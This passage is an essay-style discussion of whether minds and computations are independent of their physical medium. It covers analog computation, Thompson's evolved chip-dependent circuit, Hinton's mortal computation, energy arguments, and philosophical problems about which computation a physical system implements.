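These examples rely on intuitions about what people would call the same algorithm, so they don't prove that precise standards are impossible. Anyone can still adopt one for a particular purpose. Blass and colleagues consider only algorithms that work in separate steps, with a limited amount of work in each, so their argument doesn't directly cover the integrator. They expect wider classes of algorithms to make the problem worse.

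Others have sought something weaker than a single relation that settles when two algorithms are the same. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a family of relations that each capture the intuitive notion to some degree. It traces the hypothesis that one relation captures it to the computer scientist Robin Milner. The 2025 paper *When are two algorithms the same?* proposes a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (1998), Gurevich and Huggins had already argued that the right notion of equivalence depends on who is asking.

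This is awkward for computational functionalists, because whether a simulated person is in pain presumably doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, but on these accounts whether the simulation runs "the same algorithm" does. They can reply that consciousness depends on a particular standard for sameness, which need not match the ordinary use of the phrase, but then they have to say which standard and why. People who think an algorithm is tied to its mechanism need a strict standard, and they can't assume it is the obvious one either.

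### From relays to transistors

Some early digital computers used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. Suppose engineers rebuild a relay adding machine out of transistors, copying its logical design part by part. To add 5 and 3, both machines add the binary numbers 101 and 011, starting from the right. Each of the three columns gives a 0 and carries a 1, so the result is 1000, or 8.

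In the relay machine, a closed contact might stand for 1 and an open one for 0. In the transistor machine, about 5 volts might stand for 1 and about 0 volts for 0. If we pair closed contacts with 5 volts and open contacts with 0 volts, every digit and carry in one machine matches its counterpart in the other, whatever numbers they add.

The mapping is exact, although the hardware is always imprecise. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, gives the example of a machine in which any voltage from 4.5 to 5.5 counts as a 1. An output of 4.8 volts therefore works as well as one of 5, and small errors don't build up as long as each part restores its signal to the right range. The relay machine is much slower, and it clicks, but speed and noise aren't part of the addition procedure.

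*The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* makes the same point with a less familiar medium. It says that a mechanical adder runs the binary addition algorithm, although the adder has no software and asking which part of it is the program would make no sense. The claim is easy to accept for an adder because its physical states stand for digits that we can check column by column.

### When a physical quantity does the representing

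People often use "analog" to mean continuous and "digital" to mean discrete. Maley's 2020 paper argues this is a mistake, because analog computers also had parts that jumped between voltages. In his account, a representation is analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity it represents, and the two amounts rise together (or one falls as the other rises). Changes smaller than the device's resolution don't count. A clock whose second hand ticks is still analog, because a larger angle stands for more time. An hourglass is analog too, even though sand comes in separate grains.

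A digital representation uses numerals in particular places. In *The Physicality of Representation*, Maley points out that a 54 mm column of mercury is shorter than a 55 mm column, while the numeral "54" is no smaller than "55".

By this test the heap of pebbles is analog, because more pebbles stand for a larger total. To make it digital, the person could use columns, as on an abacus, and represent 15 with one pebble in the tens column and five in the units column. The integrator and the heap are therefore both analog, but the integrator works continuously and the heap works in steps.

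Maley also claims that analog computation depends on its medium. He thinks Marr's algorithmic and implementational levels merge in an analog computer. An electronic integrator represents the value 80 with 80 volts, and a feedback circuit makes the output voltage the integral of the input. The mechanical integrator has no such feedback and relies on the distance from the centre of a disk. According to Maley, neither device follows an algorithm in the usual sense, because each simply undergoes a physical process that we can match to a mathematical operation. The two devices have only integration in common. A digital computer, by contrast, needs a numerical procedure, such as adding up steps as the pebble method does, or the more accurate Runge–Kutta method.

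*The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* uses the word "algorithm" more broadly. Its example of an algorithm with continuous quantities is Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess at the solution of an equation. But Newton's method works in separate steps, and the integrator doesn't. A commenter on the post raises a harder case, a knotted wire that untangles itself because its surface repels itself. It is unclear whether the wire has run an algorithm for untangling.

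Two integrators on their own may have little in common besides their function, but whole analog computers can share more. Maley's 2020 paper describes an electronic computer that predicts how a block on a spring moves when a force pushes it. With a mass of 1 kg, and his values for friction and the stiffness of the spring, the equation is

$$x'' = y - 3x' - 16x$$

where $y$ is the force and $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are the block's position, velocity and acceleration. In outline, an adder combines the force, velocity and position to get the acceleration. One integrator turns the acceleration into velocity, another turns the velocity into position, and the machine feeds both results back to the adder.

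Engineers could build the same arrangement from disks, gears and rods. With suitable scale factors, each voltage in the electronic machine would then match a rotation or a position in the mechanical one at every moment, so the two machines would share an organisation as well as a result. A machine that calculated the position directly from a formula would give the same answer, but it might contain nothing that corresponded to the velocity.

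Maley answers that once we stop mentioning voltages or rotations, we are describing what the machines represent, not how they represent it, so we have moved up to Marr's computational level. This looks at least partly like a disagreement about where that level ends. The shared arrangement is more abstract than either machine, but it rules out some ways of solving the equation, as a description of an algorithm normally does.

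Piccinini, whose theory of computation Maley criticises, has a more permissive test for medium independence. A process passes if its rule depends only on differences along certain dimensions and not on any other physical properties. Maley quotes him as saying that the same computation can run in mechanical, electro-mechanical, electronic or magnetic media, provided they have enough of these dimensions and the right organisation. The mechanical integrator seems to pass, since its colour and temperature make no difference as long as the parts keep their shape.

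Maley objects that the test lets in too much. A cylinder lock responds only to the heights along the key's edge, not to the key's colour or metal, so by this test the lock computes. He adds that a thing isn't medium-independent just because it can be made from different materials. Corkscrews come in many materials and designs, but Piccinini himself counts them as medium-dependent. The objection is a problem for the test as a definition of computation, but it doesn't show that the pairing between the two analog computers fails.

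### What survives a change of medium

The standards give different verdicts on different changes of medium:

| Standard | Relays to transistors | Mechanical to electronic integrator | Mechanical integrator to pebbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outputs for the same inputs | Survives | Survives, within the accuracy of the parts | Survives only if we allow some error |
| States match throughout | Survives | Survives, within the accuracy of the parts | Fails |
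| Same basic operations (Pylyshyn) | Survives if both machines have the same basic operations | Survives if integration is a basic operation in both | Fails |
| Same states and transitions (Gurevich) | Survives if we describe both machines in digits | Does not apply, as there are no separate steps | Does not apply |
| Same physical quantity represents the values (Maley, for analog machines) | Does not apply | Fails | Fails |

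The table assumes that the mechanical integrator works continuously. If the operator moves the ball in jumps, the integrator's states match the pebble totals at the end of every step, and the verdicts in the last column become more favourable. Moschovakis's equations also still apply when transistors replace relays, and the stepwise sum stays the same when a laptop replaces the pebbles, at least if we treat each addition as a single operation. At a finer level the methods differ, because the person pushes heaps together while the laptop adds binary digits.

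Maley thinks that where neural processes are computations, they are mostly analog. One of his examples is a stretch receptor, a neuron that fires faster as the weight on its muscle increases. The firing rate represents the weight roughly as the height of a column of mercury represents the temperature. If he is right, moving a mind from a brain to a digital computer is more like moving from the integrator to the pebbles than like replacing relays with transistors. The computer could track the brain's states closely but not exactly.

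Requiring an exact match may be too strict, though. Neurons are noisy and don't respond to the same signal in exactly the same way each time. If every tiny deviation changed the algorithm, a brain would not run the same algorithm from one minute to the next. The standard therefore has to tolerate some error, and a digital simulation could in principle keep the error in each step below that limit. This answers someone who objects only to the loss of accuracy, but not someone who agrees with Maley that the physical quantity is part of an analog computation. A simulation that stores a firing rate as digits has replaced that quantity, however many digits it uses.

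## An evolved circuit that depended on its own chip

A transistor adding machine works on any chip that keeps its voltages in the right ranges. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that was much harder to transfer to another chip. A program designed it by a process like natural selection, testing every candidate on a real chip. The finished circuit relied on physical details of that chip that an ordinary digital description leaves out.

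### How Thompson evolved the circuit

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by changing the chip's memory. Thompson used only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 64-by-64 array of cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of the 100 cells did and how it exchanged signals with its neighbours.

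The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, one at 1 kHz and one at 10 kHz, by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting the ticks in each cycle of the wave, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passed on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the slower wave took a millisecond to repeat, more than 200,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible.

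The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and measured the average output voltage for each frequency. Apart from a small calibration, the score was proportional to

$$\left|\bar V_{1\,\text{kHz}} - \bar V_{10\,\text{kHz}}\right|$$

The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 by combining and altering strings from the current generation, favouring those with high scores. It made an average of 2.7 random changes per string. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

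In the first generation, the best circuit output 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect except for rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100.

Digital designers make sure that each logic gate settles at a high or low voltage before its inputs change again. Thompson's scoring did not reward this, and the waveforms midway through the run would have looked absurd to a digital designer. Thompson describes the result as a continuous system built from groups of transistors that the manufacturer had intended to work as logic gates.

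### The cells that seemed unconnected

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the circuit had such a path. A program then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. The circuit needed the 32 cells that remained.

Some of these cells had no connected path to the output. When Thompson held one in the top left of the circuit at a constant value, the output showed stray pulses or changed a little late. Doing the same to another, in the bottom right, badly damaged performance even though no neighbour used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

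Engineers who later analysed the circuit simulated its digital logic and also built a version from separate chips, but neither could tell the tones apart. They also found that the earliest circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all had the same logic diagram as its immediate ancestor, which did not respond to frequency. If the logic diagram is the circuit's algorithm, then the same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on physical details.

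A more complete simulation might still work. The engineers suspected that some unknown part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge during each pulse, but they could not confirm it. Their simulation may have failed only because it left that effect out.

### What happened when the circuit moved

Thompson wondered whether the circuit would still work on another chip of the same type, since every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances. In the 1997 experiment, he tested this by loading the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this population back to the original region, its best circuit again did worse, but another member worked perfectly. In later tests, the original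 circuit also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

Temperature also affected the circuit, because its timing depended only on the natural speed of its components. During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts at 43 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C.

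### Mortal computation

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed using this kind of dependence deliberately. An artificial neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. On digital hardware, anyone can copy the weights to another machine and get the same behaviour. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls such a model immortal, but points out that it requires a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. The alternative is to run the network on low-power analog hardware, where it learns to use the peculiarities of one device. The weights then suit only that device, and *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's conclusion that the computation is mortal because "it dies with the hardware".

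A very simple device shows why the weights don't transfer. Suppose it should double its input, $x$. It multiplies $x$ by an adjustable weight, $w$, but imperfect manufacturing also multiplies the result by a fixed gain, $g$:

$$y = g\,w\,x$$

If the gain is 0.8, training will settle on a weight of 2.5, because $0.8 \times 2.5 = 2$. On a second device with a gain of 1.25, the same weight multiplies the input by 3.125. The second device can also double numbers, but it needs a weight of 1.6.

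If each device had a single gain, an engineer could measure both devices and convert the weight. A real analog network may have millions of interacting irregularities, and there may be no known way to convert its weights. In that case, an engineer can transfer the network's knowledge by distillation, which means training a new device (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the old one (the teacher).

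*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explains why the teacher's outputs can be more useful than ordinary labels. Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat a score of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". The usual formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. Engineers can soften these probabilities by dividing each score by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities become about 55%, 33% and 12%. A label would show the student only that the picture is of a cat, whereas the softened probabilities also show that it looks much more like a dog than a lorry.

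This kind of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, so the student may reach them by different steps. That difference matters if having a mind depends on the steps. Some methods also train the student's intermediate states to resemble the teacher's.

Writers have since defined mortal computation more broadly. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* defines immortal computation relative to a common standard, such as the instruction set shared by a family of processors, and counts all other computation as mortal. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes software inseparable from its hardware, so that the system's knowledge, behaviour and functions all disappear when the hardware fails. This is a stronger claim than Hinton's point about weights. If someone has already trained a second system on the outputs, at least some of the behaviour will survive.

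### Training networks on physical devices

Engineers now build neural networks that compute directly with light, magnetism or analog electronics, and variation between devices is a practical problem. *Human-like working memory signatures emerge from intrinsically plastic artificial neurons* (2025) reports measurements of one type of magnetic component, 200 nanometres across. The standard deviation between components was about 3% of the nominal value for one property and 47% for another.

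One obvious way to train such a network is to simulate it on a digital computer and copy the resulting weights to the device. If the simulation wrongly assumes a gain of 1 in the doubling device, training will stop at a weight of 2, and the real device will multiply its input by only 1.6. Physics-aware training, which *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced, avoids this by running the real device and measuring its output. It uses a digital model only to work out which way to change each weight. In the example, the device puts out 1.6 when it should put out 2, the model shows that a larger weight would help, and training continues until the weight reaches 2.5. The digital model therefore only has to be approximately right, as *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) explains.

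However, the more closely training fits the weights to one device, the less reason there is to expect them to work on another. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) used training to select which electrodes on small electronic devices received which signals, and different arrangements worked better on two devices of the same type. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) trained light-based circuits to perform a given mathematical transformation. Training on a single device reduced its relative error to about one in a million, but the settings did not transfer reliably to other devices.

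The same paper got better results on new devices by training across 16 sampled devices at once. If $\xi_k$ stands for the manufacturing errors of device $k$, and $\theta$ for the shared settings, training reduces the average

$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} L(\theta;\xi_k)$$

where $L$ measures how far one device is from the target. Of the methods compared, this one had the lowest average error on unseen devices at every level of manufacturing variation tested. Thompson had proposed much the same remedy in 1997, when he planned to test each evolved circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures.

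Shared settings can be a compromise. With gains of 0.8 and 1.25, no single weight makes both devices double their input. The weight with the smallest total squared error is about 1.86, so one device multiplies its input by 1.49 and the other by 2.33. A larger network may have enough adjustable settings to do better. In *Small-scale photonic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks using standard telecom nonlinear modules* (2026), training that accounted for each device's sampled properties made up for nearly all the variation. But some runs failed badly when the training used a different method to keep the settings within physical limits.

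### Three ways to depend on hardware

Separating three claims makes these examples easier to assess. Let $F(\theta, d)$ be the function that device $d$ performs with settings $\theta$. Suppose device $a$ performs $f$ with settings $\theta_a$, so that $F(\theta_a, a) = f$.

- **The settings don't transfer.** Device $b$ does something else with the same settings, so $F(\theta_a, b) \neq f$. It might still perform $f$ with different ones.
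- **The function is costly elsewhere.** Other kinds of device can perform $f$, but only with much more time, energy or material.
- **The function is impossible elsewhere.** No other kind of device performs $f$ with any settings.

Thompson's experiment shows that a circuit's settings may not transfer from one chip to another, though the loss was small and further evolution repaired it. Other hardware can also tell two tones apart without much difficulty, since any circuit with a clock can do it. Thompson thinks the evolved circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, but he admits that a genius might prove him wrong.

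Hinton's mortal computation is also about settings. Distillation takes time, and the student may not capture everything the teacher did. But neither mortal computation nor the experiments with physical networks provide an example of a function that only one kind of hardware can perform.

This limits what mortal computation can show about simulated brains. Copying the strengths of a brain's connections into a standard neural network might well fail, just as a weight of 2.5 fails on the second doubling device. But the computer in the usual thought experiment simulates the device as well as its settings. If it stores both the gain of 0.8 and the weight of 2.5, it will predict an output of $2x$. Likewise, a simulation of Thompson's circuit would have to include the physical effect that the logic diagram leaves out, and a simulation of a brain would have to include any physical irregularities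 that the brain has learned to rely on.

### The argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that hardware matters for a reason that even a perfect record of settings would leave in place. Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, gives this outline:

1. Information processing in the real world depends on energy.
2. Energy depends on material substrates.
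3. So information processing depends on material substrates.
4. So substrate independence is false.

Thagard acknowledges that this isn't a strict deduction, because A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. His conclusion is also more modest than step 4 suggests. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

Thagard draws his evidence from biology and computing. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses around 20% of its energy, and he follows others in linking its growth to cooking, which made more energy available from food. The brain still runs on only about 20 watts. He cites a 2020 estimate that an artificial network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, 25 million times as much. Chips designed to work more like neurons need far less. A neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow,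 fragile and wasteful to be useful.

The weak point is the word "depends". Thagard says that A depends on B if changes in B cause important changes in A. In this sense, information processing does depend on the material, which affects speed and power consumption. But a functionalist can accept that and still hold that a machine that is slower and uses more power runs the same computation. Similarly, a car journey depends on energy, and the form of the energy depends on the engine, but petrol and electric cars can make the same journey.

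If a brain simulation needed its own power station, people would build fewer simulations, but they would still be possible, and we would not learn from this whether anyone in them was conscious. Energy does matter for Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, which requires that some civilisation could have enough energy to run a great many simulated minds. It also matters for anyone who hopes to survive death as a computer program.

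Defenders of the energy argument can reply that mere possibility matters little. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) builds on Thagard's work and proposes a test of feasibility. A system is practically medium-independent if some formal description accounts for all its known abilities, and people could implement that description in a fundamentally different material with resources they could reasonably expect to have. Chirimuuta thinks that existing digital computers and most analog ones, including the mechanical integrator, pass this test. The brain probably fails it, Chirimuuta argues, because keeping its computations separate from its chemistry would have taken too many resources to evolve.

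Chirimuuta also accepts that today's deep learning models arguably fail the test, because only specialised hardware can run them at a reasonable cost. But nobody would normally conclude that slower machines can't do the same calculations. The test helps engineers decide whether to imitate living tissue. But a system can fail it because of cost alone, so failing it doesn't show that the material is part of what makes the system think.

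If simulating a brain needed a computer the size of a planet and all the Sun's energy for a billion years, Chirimuuta would count the simulation as ruled out by the laws of nature. The brain would then come closer to an example of a function that is impossible in other hardware, but nobody has shown that simulating one needs anything like these resources. Chirimuuta leaves open whether the obstacle is today's technology or a limit of that size, and suggests estimating the resources needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signals in a neural circuit.

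### When a limit changes the function

Sometimes speed is part of the task. Thagard points out that an animal that takes too long to recognise a predator won't survive. A slow but accurate brain performs the function "identify the predator", but not the function "identify the predator in time to escape".

Thompson suggested that a circuit like his could decode data arriving over a telephone line. A simulation that ran a thousand times slower could still correctly label a recording of the tones, taking 500 seconds for each half-second burst, but on a live call it would fall further behind with every burst. The slow simulation can therefore identify the tones as the circuit does, but it can't keep up with them as they arrive. Which of these functions matters depends on what the circuit is connected to.

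A brain simulation that controlled a robot body would face the same deadlines as a brain. If the computer also simulates the surroundings, they slow down with the brain, and the deadlines lengthen to match. A simulated antelope that thinks a thousand times more slowly than a real one can still escape a simulated lion that runs a thousand times more slowly, because every event happens in the same order and takes the same number of simulated seconds. Anyone who thinks the antelope is too slow to be conscious has to explain why its speed in real time matters, since its slowness doesn't prevent it from doing anything in its own world.

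Energy can also be part of a function. Suppose neurons fire less when their glucose runs low, and this changes a hungry person's decisions. A simulation that left out glucose would then get those decisions wrong, however much electricity the computer had. *Questioning Computationalism* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's bolder suggestion that neurons have to work for their food and that this competition may be essential for intelligence. The post's first response is that software can simulate competition, as genetic algorithms have done for decades. Thompson's program, for example, made circuits compete for places in the next generation rather than for food.

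A simulation can track each neuron's glucose the same way it tracks voltage, and make neurons stop working when they run out. This would reproduce the effect of scarcity on what the brain does. Someone who thinks a mind needs a real struggle for energy would still object, but that objection is about whether physical effects matter in themselves, and it would remain even if electricity were free.

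## One logic gate that computes two functions

A computer can run the same computation as a brain only if there is a fact about which computation the brain performs. Philosophers call the problem of finding such a fact the individuation of computation. They usually introduce it with a single logic gate.

### AND or OR

A logic gate is a small circuit that turns two inputs into one output. Suppose that each wire of a gate carries either 0 or 5 volts, and that the output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. This fully describes how the gate behaves, but the logical function it computes depends on which voltage stands for 1:

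| Voltages | If 5 volts means 1 | If 5 volts means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 and 5 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 and 5 give 5 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

The middle column is the truth table for AND, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The right-hand column is the truth table for OR, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

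In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) discusses this example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak. Engineers usually let the higher voltage stand for 1, but nothing in the circuit favours this convention. Sprevak concludes that we can't identify the gate's function without knowing what its voltages represent.

The ambiguity may be only a matter of names, though. If we swap every 0 and 1 in the AND table, we get the OR table. AND and OR therefore have the same structure under a standard that pairs the states of one process with the states of another. Someone who thinks a mind depends on structure can say it doesn't matter which voltage we call 1.

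### A gate with three levels

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that is harder to deal with. It responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise:

| | Input B low | Input B medium | Input B high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input A low** | Low | Medium | Medium |
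| **Input A medium** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Input A high** | Medium | Medium | High |

To use this gate with two digits, one has to decide whether medium counts as 0 or 1. If medium counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If medium counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes OR. For example, inputs of 5 volts (medium) and 2 volts (low) produce an output of about 5 volts, which means 0 AND 0 = 0 on the first reading and 1 OR 0 = 1 on the second.

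On both readings, high voltages mean 1 and low voltages mean 0, so the readings don't differ by a swap of names. A sceptic might still suspect that the ambiguity is superficial, because AND and OR are mirror images of each other. Shagrir's next gate computes two functions that are not mirror images. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as 0, the gate computes XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. If medium counts as 1, it computes OR.

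Suppose an engineer feeds the same two inputs to both gates. If medium counts as 0, the pair can add. Two high inputs make the AND gate's output high and the XOR gate's output medium, which reads as 10, the binary numeral for 2. If medium counts as 1, both gates are OR gates, and the same voltages give 1 and 1. Renaming the digits cannot turn one machine into the other, because the two OR gates' outputs always match, while the adder's two outputs match for some inputs and differ for others.

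A gate can also compute AND on both readings. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. When both inputs are medium, the output is medium, so the gate turns two 0s into a 0 on one reading and two 1s into a 1 on the other. People could therefore agree about which function a device computes and still disagree about what state it is in.

Larger machines can have the same ambiguity. Shagrir argues that for any machine made of logic gates, engineers could in principle build a device that simultaneously implements that machine and a different one with the same number of gates. They would have little practical reason to do so.

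### Rocks and walls

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued for a much broader ambiguity. In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

The proof relies on the claim that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings is always changing it slightly. (Putnam also assumes that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous.) Call the rock's state in the first minute after noon $r_1$, its state in the next minute $r_2$, and so on. We can then match these states with the states of any machine we like, such as a switch that alternates between A and B, or a simplified traffic light:

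| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Switch | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $r_1$ | A | Red |
| 12:01 | $r_2$ | B | Green |
| 12:02 | $r_3$ | A | Amber |
| 12:03 | $r_4$ | B | Red |
| 12:04 | $r_5$ | A | Green |
| 12:05 | $r_6$ | B | Amber |

To make the rock a switch, we define two broader physical states by joining the narrow ones with "or":

$$a = r_1 \lor r_3 \lor r_5, \qquad b = r_2 \lor r_4 \lor r_6$$

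During these six minutes, state $b$ of the rock always follows state $a$, and $a$ always follows $b$, as the switch requires. For the traffic light, we define red as $r_1 \lor r_4$, green as $r_2 \lor r_5$, and amber as $r_3 \lor r_6$. The same method works for any sequence of states. Because the rock never repeats a state, we never have to give one physical state two labels.

Searle similarly argued that a big enough wall implements the WordStar word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He didn't prove this, but Jack Copeland later did, for any object with enough distinguishable parts. Copeland's proof allows the labels to move to different parts of the object over time.

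If every object implements every automaton, and implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, then every rock has a mind. Putnam and Searle both use this absurd result to argue against the view that computation is enough. Searle also concludes that computation exists only relative to an observer, and that the claim that the brain is a computer therefore has no clear sense. Shagrir points out that a rock would also be finding a number's prime factors by a slow method and by every faster method at once, so computer scientists would have no reason to look for better algorithms.

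Putnam's proof doesn't apply directly to machines with inputs and outputs. Someone could insist that a mind's inputs and outputs must be of particular biological kinds, such as signals from the eyes and to the muscles, which a rock doesn't have. Putnam replied that functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, because a brain and a rock would both implement every automaton on the inside and only their inputs and outputs would distinguish them.

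### Chalmers's conditions

Most critics of these arguments reply that implementing a computation requires more than a mapping from physical states to formal ones. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) develops a stricter account in stages.

Chalmers begins with reliability. A working traffic light turns from red to green even if a lorry goes past or the weather changes. The rock went from $r_1$ to $r_2$ only because of its exact surroundings, and if they had been slightly different, it might have entered a state that has no label. He therefore requires that if the system were in a state labelled red, it would move to one labelled green, however it had reached the red state.

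He also requires the right transitions for states that never occurred. Suppose that the traffic light has a flashing state for emergencies, and that red must follow flashing. The light was working normally between 12:00 and 12:06, so our mapping doesn't match flashing with any state of the rock. It reproduces one run of the machine but not the machine's whole rule. (Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that transitions that never happen can't make a difference to experience.)

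Chalmers then shows that these two requirements are surprisingly easy to meet. The system needs only a clock, which reliably passes through a series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. Write $[2,1]$ for "the clock is in state 2 and the dial is at 1". We can label the combinations like this:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
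|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | Red | Green | Amber | Red |
| **Dial at 2** | Flashing | Red | Green | Amber |

The dial was at 1, so the bottom row never happened. But if the dial had been at 2, the clock would still have moved from 1 to 2, and the system would have gone from flashing to red. Every transition in the rule is now reliable, including the unused ones. The same trick works for any automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are only slightly harder, because the system also needs something that records the inputs. Shagrir notes that a rock with a suitable recording device would test whether numbers are prime.

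This works because the traffic light's states have no internal structure. "Red" is a single label, and we can attach it to any combination of clock and dial. Chalmers therefore replaces the finite-state automaton with what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of smaller states:

$$(S_1, S_2, \ldots, S_n)$$

Each item on the list has to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. For every possible combination of items, the parts must together cause the next combination that the rule requires. A machine with 100 two-state parts has $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, and the physical system has to behave correctly in all of them. A clock and a dial can't meet the requirement for separate parts, because we would have to read all 100 items off the same two.

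Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock and the clock with its dial, and they undermine the case for Searle's wall. This doesn't prove that a rock lacks the necessary structure, but Shagrir says that, to his knowledge, nobody has produced a proof like Putnam's that satisfies the conditions. Rocks still implement very simple automata, such as one that stays in a single state. Chalmers accepts this, and it seems harmless because, as Shagrir remarks, mass is an objective property even though every object has it.

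Shagrir's gates also meet the conditions, whether they are read as AND or as OR. Their inputs and outputs are separate parts, they respond reliably to all nine combinations of inputs, and each digit corresponds to an unbroken range of voltages rather than an odd assortment of physical states. So although Chalmers's account can explain why a rock isn't a word processor, it gives no basis for choosing between two readings of one gate.

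### A weighing scale that finds primes

Chalmers's test for separate parts admits some mappings it should exclude. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah describes a weighing scale that seems to check whether a number is prime. The weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grams, each with its own place on the scale, and each represents one binary digit. Putting the 16-gram and 1-gram weights on the scale represents 10001, or 17, and the pointer moves to 17 grams. If we label that position "prime", label 18 grams "not prime", and label the other positions in the same way, the scale gives the right answer for every number up to 31.

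The inputs are in separate places, and the scale would have responded correctly to any other number. But it only adds up weights, and whoever writes the labels has to work out which numbers are prime. Mallah shows that the labels are even more flexible. If the absence of some weights can stand for 1, an empty scale can "compute" that 17 is prime.

Mallah solves this by limiting how much information a physical state may carry. The pointer's position reveals exactly which weights were on the scale, but the answer "prime" doesn't reveal which prime number someone entered. Mallah counts the scale as a false implementation because its physical state keeps information about the inputs that the formal answer omits.

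Applied strictly, this rule would also seem to exclude both readings of Shagrir's three-level AND/OR gate. On the AND reading, a low output means that both inputs were 0, which can't be inferred from an output of 0 alone. But Mallah considers the rule too strict in some cases, and a computationalist who used it against the three-level gate would have to make sure it didn't also exclude ordinary computers, whose exact voltages may carry traces of earlier inputs. Sprevak's simpler gate satisfies the rule on both readings.

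### What makes it an AND gate

The circuit may not determine whether a gate computes AND or OR. Shagrir and Sprevak think this depends on the content of the gate's states, meaning what they represent.

Shagrir compares the three-level adder with an ordinary two-level adder. If two people use these machines to add, we would naturally say that the machines perform the same computation, even though the three-level machine could also serve as two OR gates. Suppose the three-level machine's owner then uses it for a task in which medium voltages count as 1. The two machines no longer perform the same computation, although neither has changed physically. Shagrir infers that the difference must come from outside the machine's physical properties, and proposes that it comes from content.

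Suppose low and medium voltages both represent apples, and high voltages represent oranges. The gate then computes AND, because low and medium count as the same value. If someone moves the gate to a place where medium voltages represent oranges, it computes OR. But if the voltages come to represent green and red things instead of apples and oranges, and the grouping stays the same, the gate still computes the same function.

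One objection is that a gate responds to voltages, not to what they represent. Shagrir agrees that content does not affect how the circuit behaves, and claims only that it affects how we should classify the circuit. This may be enough for computer science, but it is awkward for a computational theory of consciousness. If consciousness depends on computation, and computation depends on what a system's states represent, then two physically identical brains in different surroundings could differ in whether they are conscious.

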